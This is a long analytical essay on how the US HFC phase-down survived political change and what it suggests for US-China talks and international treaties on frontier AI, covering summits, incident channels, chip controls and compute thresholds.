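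Congress did so in the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, part of a year-end government funding and pandemic relief bill that Trump signed on December 27, 2020. The act requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036, and prevented states from adding new restrictions on certain uses for at least five years. It covers the same HFCs as the Kigali Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown*. NRDC's *It Was a Cool Year to Curb HFCs* describes the timetable as the one the United States would have to follow under the amendment.

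The United States had thus put the substance of the amendment into domestic law almost two years before it joined. That probably made ratification easier, because the treaty did not impose a new phase-down on American companies. It also protected those companies' access to markets abroad.

Biden ordered the State Department in January 2021 to prepare the amendment for the Senate within 60 days. In May, when EPA proposed its first rules under the AIM Act, NRDC (2021) still expected him to send the amendment to the Senate that year. The Senate approved it on September 21, 2022, by 69 votes to 27, with 64 needed. The Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans must have voted for it. The United States formally joined on October 31. The Harvard program counted 137 other parties that had already joined at the time of the Senate vote.

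### The Senate's condition on China

Before approving the amendment, senators voted 96 to 0 to add language on China. They declared that China was not a developing country and required the secretary of state to propose that the Protocol's parties stop treating it as one.

The condition challenged part of the bargain behind the amendment, because China had accepted a 2024 freeze as a developing country. But the Senate required only that the United States propose changing China's status. The other parties, including China, would have to agree to any change, and American ratification did not depend on whether they did. Senators could therefore vote to challenge China's status and still approve the treaty on the same day. China remains in Group 1.

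### Still a party in 2026

Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement again after he returned to office in 2025. That July, it looked as if he might leave the Montreal Protocol too. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, reported that the administration had not confirmed whether it would attend that month's technical talks and wanted to cancel US funding for the treaty.

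In November 2025, the United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference for the first time, according to Outlook India's *The US Did Not Send An Official Delegation To COP* (2025). But it did take part that month in the Montreal Protocol's annual meeting in Nairobi. *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) records that the American delegation asked to add an item on the "optimization" of the Protocol to the agenda. Asking to discuss how the Protocol runs suggests that the United States intends to stay in it, or at least has not decided to leave.

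In April 2026, Rabe wrote that Trump could start to withdraw from the Kigali Amendment but had not done so. On October 15, *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026) still counted the United States as a member, along with China and India.

### The rules EPA relaxed

At home, the administration has weakened rules related to the phase-down. In May 2026, EPA revised a Biden-era rule that restricts which refrigerants companies may use in new equipment. The revision, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), lets new supermarket systems use refrigerants with a global warming potential of up to 1,400 until 2032. The old limits were 150 or 300, depending on the system. The revision also extends the deadline for semiconductor makers to replace certain cooling equipment to 2030, and lets builders keep installing home air conditioners whose specified parts were made in or imported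 into the United States before 2025.

The Kigali Amendment doesn't require any of these restrictions, since it lets each government choose which uses to restrict. Refindustry, a trade publication, notes that the AIM Act's own cuts in production and imports remain in force. They stand at 40 percent until 2028 and deepen in 2029 and 2036.

In the new rule, EPA calls the AIM Act "inherently inflationary", but in the announcement, EPA (2026) accepted that the act's requirements, including those cuts, bind it "unless and until Congress amends federal law." An administration this hostile to the policy would be unlikely to concede that if it had found a way around the law.

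The change could still weaken the phase-down indirectly. If supermarkets keep buying equipment that needs HFCs while the supply shrinks, prices will rise, and companies may ask Congress to relax the cuts. The industry's two main trade associations made a version of this argument when they opposed the delay for supermarkets, according to NRDC's *EPA Undermines the HFC Phasedown*. NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026), filed on July 20, challenges the new rule in court.

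### The missing money

The United States has been less reliable in keeping its promise to pay. In 2025, Trump asked Congress to take back $437 million already approved for international organizations and programs, which would have ended funding for the Protocol. By April 2026, according to Rabe, Congress had halted US contributions to the Multilateral Fund, which had historically made up a quarter of the Fund's revenue.

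The parties returned to Kigali in November 2026 for their annual meeting, where they had to set the Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the Protocol's technical panel estimated developing countries' needs at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. After negotiating past midnight, the parties agreed on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million of this is new money and the rest is carried over from earlier budgets.

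The Secretariat's description of the result as "continued and adequate support" is generous, since the total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate. It is also nearly $300 million less than the Fund's largest budget, which the parties adopted in 2023. An American share of a quarter would have been almost $250 million of that budget, so its loss could explain most of the drop. But the Fund also held a lot of unspent money, which gave other donors a reason to offer less.

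The shortfall matters most for the countries that bargained hardest over money. India's freeze begins in 2028, midway through the new budget period. At the 2025 meeting, India, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain stressed the need for adequate and predictable funding. India could use the Protocol's clause on inadequate support to delay its obligations without leaving the amendment.

### Statements, rules and treaties compared

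The table sets out how each kind of American commitment has fared.

| Commitment | Form it took in the United States | What later governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements on HFCs with China and India, 2013–2016 | Announcements by the president | Had nothing to revoke |
| Paris Agreement | Treaty that Obama joined without a Senate vote | Trump left, Biden rejoined, Trump left again |
| Limits on the refrigerants in new equipment | EPA rules | EPA postponed several deadlines, some to 2032 |
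| Payments to the Multilateral Fund | Money that Congress approves | Congress halted them |
| HFC phase-down | Treaty amendment with Senate consent, and a statute | Left it in force |

In their statements, the leaders mainly promised to work for an amendment. The parties adopted one while Obama was still president, so it mattered little that the statements did not really outlast him. If the talks had run into 2017, Trump could have dropped the statements without withdrawing from anything or even announcing a change of policy.

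A treaty was not enough by itself either, as the Paris Agreement shows. The Senate's consent made the Kigali Amendment politically harder to leave, though Rabe's account implies that Trump could start withdrawing on his own. The AIM Act has probably done more to protect the phase-down. American companies would still have to follow the act if Trump left the amendment. If Congress repealed the act, the United States would still be obliged to the other parties to make its cuts, but EPA would be back roughly where the court left it after 2017.

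The act was hard to pass because it needed a vote of Congress, and it is hard to repeal for the same reason. Rabe found no formal attempt to repeal it. One member introduced a resolution to overturn some of EPA's HFC rules, but Congress did not adopt it. Payments to the Fund had no such protection, because Congress can stop them by not approving the money.

Legal form is only part of the difference from the Paris Agreement. Limits on carbon dioxide threaten large industries that oppose them, but many of the companies affected by HFC limits had asked for them, so it is hard to know how the AIM Act would have fared if the industry had wanted it repealed.

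### Companies, states and export markets

American companies had already spent money on the transition. By NRDC's count, more than 2,800 supermarkets and food stores had installed equipment that uses carbon dioxide or other alternatives to HFCs. Manufacturers that had redesigned their products stood to lose if competitors could keep selling the old ones. Rabe adds that the industry's factories are spread over many states and congressional districts, which gives members of both parties a reason to support it.

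Industry support seems to have protected the phase-down better than the rules that carry it out. The main associations opposed the supermarket delay and lost to a smaller group of companies that wanted it. Rabe also mentions companies that have sued over how EPA distributes HFC allowances, the permits to produce or import the gases. A federal appeals court upheld that system in August 2025, but one refrigerant company is still arguing in another court that the AIM Act itself is unconstitutional.

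State governments also help protect federal HFC law. Nineteen state attorneys general objected to EPA's plans in November 2025. The AIM Act's limits on new state rules expired in January 2026, and Rabe expects many states to replace federal HFC law with their own if Washington weakens it much further. The prospect of many different state laws helped get the act passed, and it now gives companies a reason to defend the act.

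Trade rules also matter more now, because the ban on HFC trade with non-parties, which can begin in 2033, gives members a good reason not to leave. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (November 18, 2026). If the United States were outside the amendment, its exporters could lose access to nearly all of them. Rabe reports that avoiding such a loss remains a priority for the industry.

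Other governments have not followed the American retreat. Seven more parties ratified the amendment in the year to November 2026. China has required companies to hold HFC quotas since 2024. At an anniversary meeting in September 2026, its environment ministry promised that China would keep fulfilling its treaty obligations, according to Legal Daily (2026).

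## 2023 to 2026: what the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese presidents made commitments on AI at five summits between November 2023 and November 2026. These commitments have mostly led to further talks between the two governments. By contrast, the earlier deals on HFCs gave the Montreal Protocol's parties something specific to negotiate, though the parties took years to start.

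The first agreement came in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), they discussed those risks, global governance and "issues of mutual concern". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. Both sides called it constructive and wanted to continue the talks.

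Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is still the most specific thing the two countries have agreed on AI, because it rules out leaving a particular decision to a machine.

The two governments also gave up little by agreeing to this. Neither had announced any wish to automate that decision, and neither offered the other a way to check its compliance. They left open how much AI may do before that decision, for example in detecting an attack or recommending a response.

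Donald Trump took office two months later. In April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, noted that his administration had not indicated whether it would continue the AI talks. The Geneva dialogue, like the joint statements on HFCs, had created nothing that a new president would need to revoke, and it lapsed until 2026.

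### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters* (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on May 19. The two leaders signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

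Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. That explanation is flattering to China, and there was also pressure inside the United States. By September, prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation of AI.

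### Washington, September 2026

The first exchange on AI under Trump took place during trade talks on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington. China called it "candid, in-depth and constructive" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, focused on setting up a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

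When the presidents met on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). In China's account of the talks, Xi also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

The White House published the results late on September 25 in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the passages on AI from both.

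| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one | The same |

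The two versions are so similar that negotiators probably settled most of the wording together. The clearest difference is in what they call the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese government continued to use "AI".

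Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas the White House uses its term for AI in general. This difference could matter if the United States and China ever agreed on a limit. The Kigali Amendment avoids this kind of problem by listing each HFC it covers.

The two versions also differ on whether the dialogue already existed. The White House wrote as if it did, which fits the exchange held during the trade talks, while the Chinese wording suggests that the two sides still had to set it up. However, both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so both apparently counted the September talks as an earlier exchange.

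Neither government defined an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The fact sheet does not include that criterion. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore keep quiet about a serious failure at one of its companies without clearly breaking the agreement.

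The channel could still be useful. If an AI system made by a company in one country attacked networks in the other, a quick explanation might keep the second government from treating it as a deliberate attack. But a duty to warn is different from a limit, because both countries could comply fully and still build whatever systems they liked.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China's text does not link the memorandum to AI.

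### Whether the dialogue met in November

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn.

Bessent said more in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the presidents' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also said the governments were still setting up the incident channel, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026).

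A week later the talks had still not happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and their governments may count that as the exchange. The Korea Times had taken the November date to mean that meeting. But China's account of the summit mentions no session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. The exchange that Bessent described would also need people who test AI models, so a conversation between presidents would be a poor substitute.

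### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi both had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He named no specific guardrails and said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The quotation comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and its wording may have passed through translation. *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, quotes him as saying "joint guardrails".

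This was a change in tone for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It may have been little more than that, since BigGo Finance reported that he also said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed strong AI regulations and would not allow them.

The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) includes a fuller quotation, in which he added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

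These are two different rules. The first would require a person to take part in every military decision involving AI, including whether a drone fires at a single vehicle. The second would cover only major actions, so it would allow many autonomous weapons. Bessent did not say which one the presidents had accepted, or what "involved" would require. The word could cover a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

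*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) republishes China's account, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The report does not mention guardrails or military AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". This is a general aim that Xi had already stated in September, and Xinhua presents it as his own view. Trump, in the report, calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

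Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Nine days after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's account of the conversation may well be accurate, since it is compatible with Xi's remark about human control. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons is narrower but much firmer, because both governments wrote it down. If they later disagree about what the presidents decided in Shenzhen, they will have no common text to consult.

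### The AI texts beside the HFC texts

The table compares the written commitments on AI with the two that Obama and Xi made on HFCs in 2013. It leaves out what Trump and Bessent told broadcasters, and uses China's account for Shenzhen.

| Text | What the two countries would control | Treaty named | Next step | Money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunnylands, June 2013 | Production and consumption of HFCs | Montreal Protocol, alongside the climate treaties | None | None | None |
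| St Petersburg, September 2013 | The same | The same | A contact group open to all the Protocol's parties | Financial support, as a subject for the group | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Who decides to use nuclear weapons | None | None | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Nothing | None | A dialogue and an incident channel | None | Next exchange by or in November 2026 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing specific; AI should stay under human control | None | None on AI | None | None |

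The AI texts are stronger only in that they set dates. In September 2026 the two governments gave themselves about two months for the next exchange, but a deadline helps little if nobody can tell whether they met it.

The largest gap is that none of these texts identifies something measurable for the two countries to control. Negotiators could bargain over quantities of HFCs, but nobody can set a baseline for "risks and benefits". An agreement on AI would need something that governments can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model.

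But Sunnylands may be too high a standard for the September 2026 texts. They look more like the US–China climate statement of April 2013, which did not mention HFCs but led to the Sunnylands sentence eight weeks later. A vague dialogue can therefore produce something specific quickly.

But Todd Stern and Xie Zhenhua, who negotiated that sentence, had advantages that the AI dialogue lacks. Their governments had publicly named them, they already knew each other, and they could draw on the North American proposal. The two governments have not announced who leads the AI dialogue, and they have no draft treaty text to work from.

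The AI talks also began as part of trade negotiations. This has brought them to the attention of senior officials, as happened with HFCs when Xie took them up, but it also makes them vulnerable if the trade talks fail. The current trade truce expires in January 2027, and BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it.

### Chip controls and export controls

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips while Trump and Xi were discussing guardrails. On November 16, it announced a rule further restricting Chinese access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia. The rule took effect on November 19, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Chinese AI developers had been getting around earlier controls by renting chips in data centers abroad. The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese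 companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

China had proposed controls of its own in October. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, though foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

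The two countries also had smaller disputes. CISS lists American restrictions on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters, and possible security reviews of Chinese AI models. In China, a government database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. CISS worries that a cycle of these measures could undermine the dialogue.

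In mid-November the United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about the agreement, Mao Ning said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, according to Zeng (2026) of China News Service.

Foreign trade rules gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to want a common schedule for HFCs, whereas the chip controls cut Chinese companies off from chips they want to buy. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that further curbs will only make its companies more self-sufficient. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that any US proposal to limit computing power would be another way to keep China behind.

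One could argue that the controls help, because the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for limits that both countries accept. Bessent did not suggest such a trade in November. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and described a relationship in which they reduce shared risks while still competing. Trump's wish to preserve American leadership also makes the trade hard to imagine for now.

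Unlike the joint texts, both countries' controls define which chips, models or computing clusters they cover, and an agreement could borrow those definitions. But each government drew up its list to restrict what the other could get, not to limit what its own companies build.

### The UN and "global governance"

The two governments disagree about whether international bodies should have any authority over AI. On September 28, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the new dialogue could serve as a framework for governing AI worldwide, and suggested that its focus on safety and alerts reflected American thinking more than Chinese. Guo replied that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for building a global system, according to Sputnik (2026). Xinhua (2026) reports that he also said China was willing to keep talking with the United States.

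The United States takes nearly the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. Kratsios did not name the UN in these remarks, but his objection would plainly cover a UN body with power to limit AI.

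China prefers to handle AI through the UN, much as it early on preferred to handle HFCs in the UN climate talks, where action on them was least likely. This preference therefore does not prove that China wants binding limits on AI soon. The United States has changed more, since it promoted international controls on HFCs and now objects in principle to international control of AI.

The G20 shows the same change. The United States welcomed the group's statement on HFCs in 2013. It is hosting this year's summit, and Trump and Xi plan to attend each other's meetings, but Stan reports that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

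## Whether a US–China deal must come first if an existing treaty is to limit AI

The United States and China have not named a treaty in any of their commitments on AI. Governments that want limits must therefore decide whether to wait for the two countries or begin without them. The case for waiting has four steps:

1. The United States and China have most of the world's capability to build advanced AI.
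2. Neither will accept limits that the other escapes.
3. A treaty body that decides by consensus cannot act against them.
4. They must therefore make a deal of their own before an existing treaty can limit AI.

People who hold this view can cite HFCs, since the Sunnylands agreement came more than two years before formal negotiations on an amendment. But there are objections to every step of their argument, and the conclusion is stronger than those steps support.

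### Who can build advanced AI

The United States outspends China on AI, and together they outspend the rest of the world, according to the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that two countries and a limited number of companies held the capacity to turn AI into weapons (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

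This capability may belong to companies rather than governments. Wilkinson and colleagues write that private companies increasingly control the computing power and the most advanced ("frontier") models. Both governments can still regulate companies on their own territory, and both already restrict exports of AI technology. It is less clear whether they would use that power. Chinese chemical companies delayed limits on HFCs for years, although the government could have overruled them.

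The US and Chinese lead over other countries may also be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A US–China deal would therefore have to include other countries soon, even if it came first.

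### Whether each country would insist on binding the other

Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a gap of about seven months. With a lead that short, neither government has much reason to stop first.

However, the United States accepted limits on HFCs before China had to. Developed countries' cuts began in 2019, five years before China's freeze. AI differs because a few more years of development might give China a strategic advantage, which a few more years of HFC production did not.

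Governments also restrict AI at home without waiting for rivals. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the European Union's bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as well as China's binding rules on chatbots, which mainly serve to control information. But these rules restrict how people use AI and do not stop a company from building a more capable system. Even so, China has relaxed some of its rules to avoid holding back its industry.

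A better counterexample is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. Governments sometimes accept one-sided limits on things they do not much want. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to have had this kind of limit in mind at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

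Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They also say that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If they are right, each country would refuse limits even if the other accepted them, and a bilateral deal would be no easier to reach than a multilateral one.

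They wrote in March 2026, before the two governments resumed talks on AI, but those talks have not produced limits either. Their point about China applies more to some kinds of inspection than to others. In the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe, the two countries would tell each other about their data centers and large training runs but keep their model weights and algorithms secret.

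### Whether a treaty body could act without them

Many treaty bodies can vote when they fail to reach consensus, as the Montreal Protocol's parties could have done on HFCs, and the UN General Assembly can endorse a new treaty by a majority. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a vote would leave American and Chinese developers free to continue if their governments stayed out. The Security Council can bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

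The third step's conclusion is therefore correct, but consensus is not the reason. The United States and China could keep limits off their own companies even if no treaty body made decisions by consensus. Consensus matters more for smaller states, which can use it to delay an agreement they could not otherwise stop.

### Why the order does not follow

These steps show that limits on frontier AI will not work without American and Chinese consent, but not that this consent has to come first. The two governments could negotiate inside a treaty body from the start, or accept a text that others had drafted.

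The US–China deal on HFCs came after island states and the North American governments had proposed amendments, but before the Kigali Amendment was adopted. Those earlier proposals are partly why Todd Stern and Xie Zhenhua could write a useful sentence in about a week.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the United States and China must reach an understanding before a treaty body adopts limits on frontier AI. Other countries could start working out what to measure and drafting a text before those two agree.

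### What arms control suggests

The main Cold War treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons fit this narrower claim. Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union presented rival drafts in 1965 and identical ones in August 1967, after settling a dispute over how NATO members might share nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons then obtained a promise on disarmament in the remaining talks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but France and China stayed out until 1992, and India has never joined.

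Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in 1971, and the superpowers again presented identical drafts. The resulting convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program after joining. Great powers may agree more readily to a treaty if it gives others no way to check their compliance.

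Multilateral talks on chemical weapons had been going on for about a decade when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention two years later.

In all three cases, a smaller power or a multilateral conference began the work, and the superpowers reached an understanding before other governments adopted the text. But in each case governments were writing a new treaty rather than adding to an existing one. Scher and colleagues note that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty have never amended them. The Montreal Protocol's parties, by contrast, had adopted four amendments before Kigali. The history of arms control therefore gives little reason to expect that governments would extend an existing security treaty to AI.

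The landmine ban, by contrast, was negotiated outside an existing treaty. In 1996, governments working by consensus under the UN's convention on certain conventional weapons agreed only to partial restrictions on mines. Canada then invited countries that wanted a complete ban to negotiate their own, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined, but the ban's members have still destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The ban has been less secure in wartime, and in 2025 five European members that border Russia decided to leave.

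A similar ban would do less for frontier AI. Every country that destroys its landmines removes some of the danger, even if Russia keeps its own, but the main risk from AI would hardly change if 100 countries without a frontier developer promised not to build superintelligence.

### How HFCs differ from AI

| | HFCs | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A universal treaty that its parties regularly amended | No treaty that limits how capable AI systems may be |
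| Money | An established fund for developing countries | A proposed fund for building AI capacity |
| Technical advice | Panels with decades of experience | A new UN scientific panel |
| Quantity to limit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Probably the computing used in training |
| Substitutes | On sale or close to it | Existing and specialized models |
| Military value | Little | High |
| Time | Seven years from first proposal to amendment | Guterres has asked for a framework within a year |

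Some existing treaties could cover part of the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons by any method, so its members could add duties for AI companies. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could regulate autonomous weapons. Members of both treaties usually decide by consensus, and neither treaty has a fund or technical panels like the Montreal Protocol's. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

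*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how other international bodies have mostly put AI on their agendas and adopted non-binding commitments. If the United States and China agreed on a limit now, they would have no obvious international body to take it to.

Most proposals would regulate AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This would be easier to measure than it may seem, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a small number of suppliers, and inspectors could find and count them. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The highest is 25,000 times the lowest, although some would trigger oversight and others a ban. By comparison, the rival HFC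 baselines for a fast-growing country differed by a factor of about five.

A fixed compute limit also restricts capability less over time, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. A tonne of HFC-134a, by contrast, will warm the climate as much in 2036 as it did in 2016. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and they cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. At the estimated rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about 15 months later.

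Scher and colleagues try to solve this in two ways. A technical body could change some of the treaty's detailed definitions without a full amendment, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties can adjust their schedules. Governments would also ban research that makes AI more capable. The Kigali Amendment has no similar ban, so it leaves chemists free to invent new refrigerants.

It was also easier to win support for HFC limits because buyers could switch to another refrigerant and still have air conditioning. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing AI models, and companies could build specialized systems, such as those for self-driving cars. That would preserve many of the benefits of AI, but it would not give companies a substitute for the more capable systems they want to build.

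It would also give AI companies no replacement product to sell, so they would lack the motive that Honeywell and DuPont had. Their executives do ask for rules. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the Security Council meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. But according to Xinhua, he asked governments for common standards and incident reporting, not for a limit on what his company could train.

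AI's military value probably matters most. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council in November that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI targeting. A country might gain an advantage in war by cheating on AI limits, whereas cheating on HFCs could make it some money. The United States and China would therefore want much more assurance of each other's compliance than they needed at Sunnylands, and they may have to work out between themselves how to provide it.

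These differences partly offset each other. The military stakes of AI make an early understanding between the United States and China more important than it was for HFCs. But even a good understanding might achieve nothing without a treaty to put it into effect, so other governments have reason to start building institutions now.

### Who could withhold chips, sites or consent

India could slow the HFC talks because the parties worked by consensus and expected its cooling industry to grow. Several countries have more immediate power over AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. South Korean companies supply much of the specialized memory for these chips.

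The draft treaty relies on these suppliers, because its members would stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. The Dutch and South Korean governments could join such a treaty. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, and China would almost certainly object to its joining the treaty, so the United States would probably have to arrange Taiwan's cooperation separately.

Countries that host data centers also have some power, because they could refuse inspections or offer developers a place to escape limits. Most of the largest data centers are in the United States and China, but Chinese developers have rented chips in other countries to get around American controls.

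Malaysia's foreign minister has already complained to the UN General Assembly that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" if others make the decisions about AI, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). A government with that complaint might ask for a lot in return for admitting inspectors.

Countries with neither chips nor data centers can still set conditions as buyers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and would make this a condition of sale. A small country is unlikely to be able to impose that condition alone, but a large group of buyers might be.

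### What India has said

India's ministers have talked mainly about inclusion and national choice. In July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that India wanted a safe, trustworthy and inclusive future for AI (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). In September, foreign minister S. Jaishankar called for a greater role for the Global South, while other leaders sought oversight of frontier models (Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026)).

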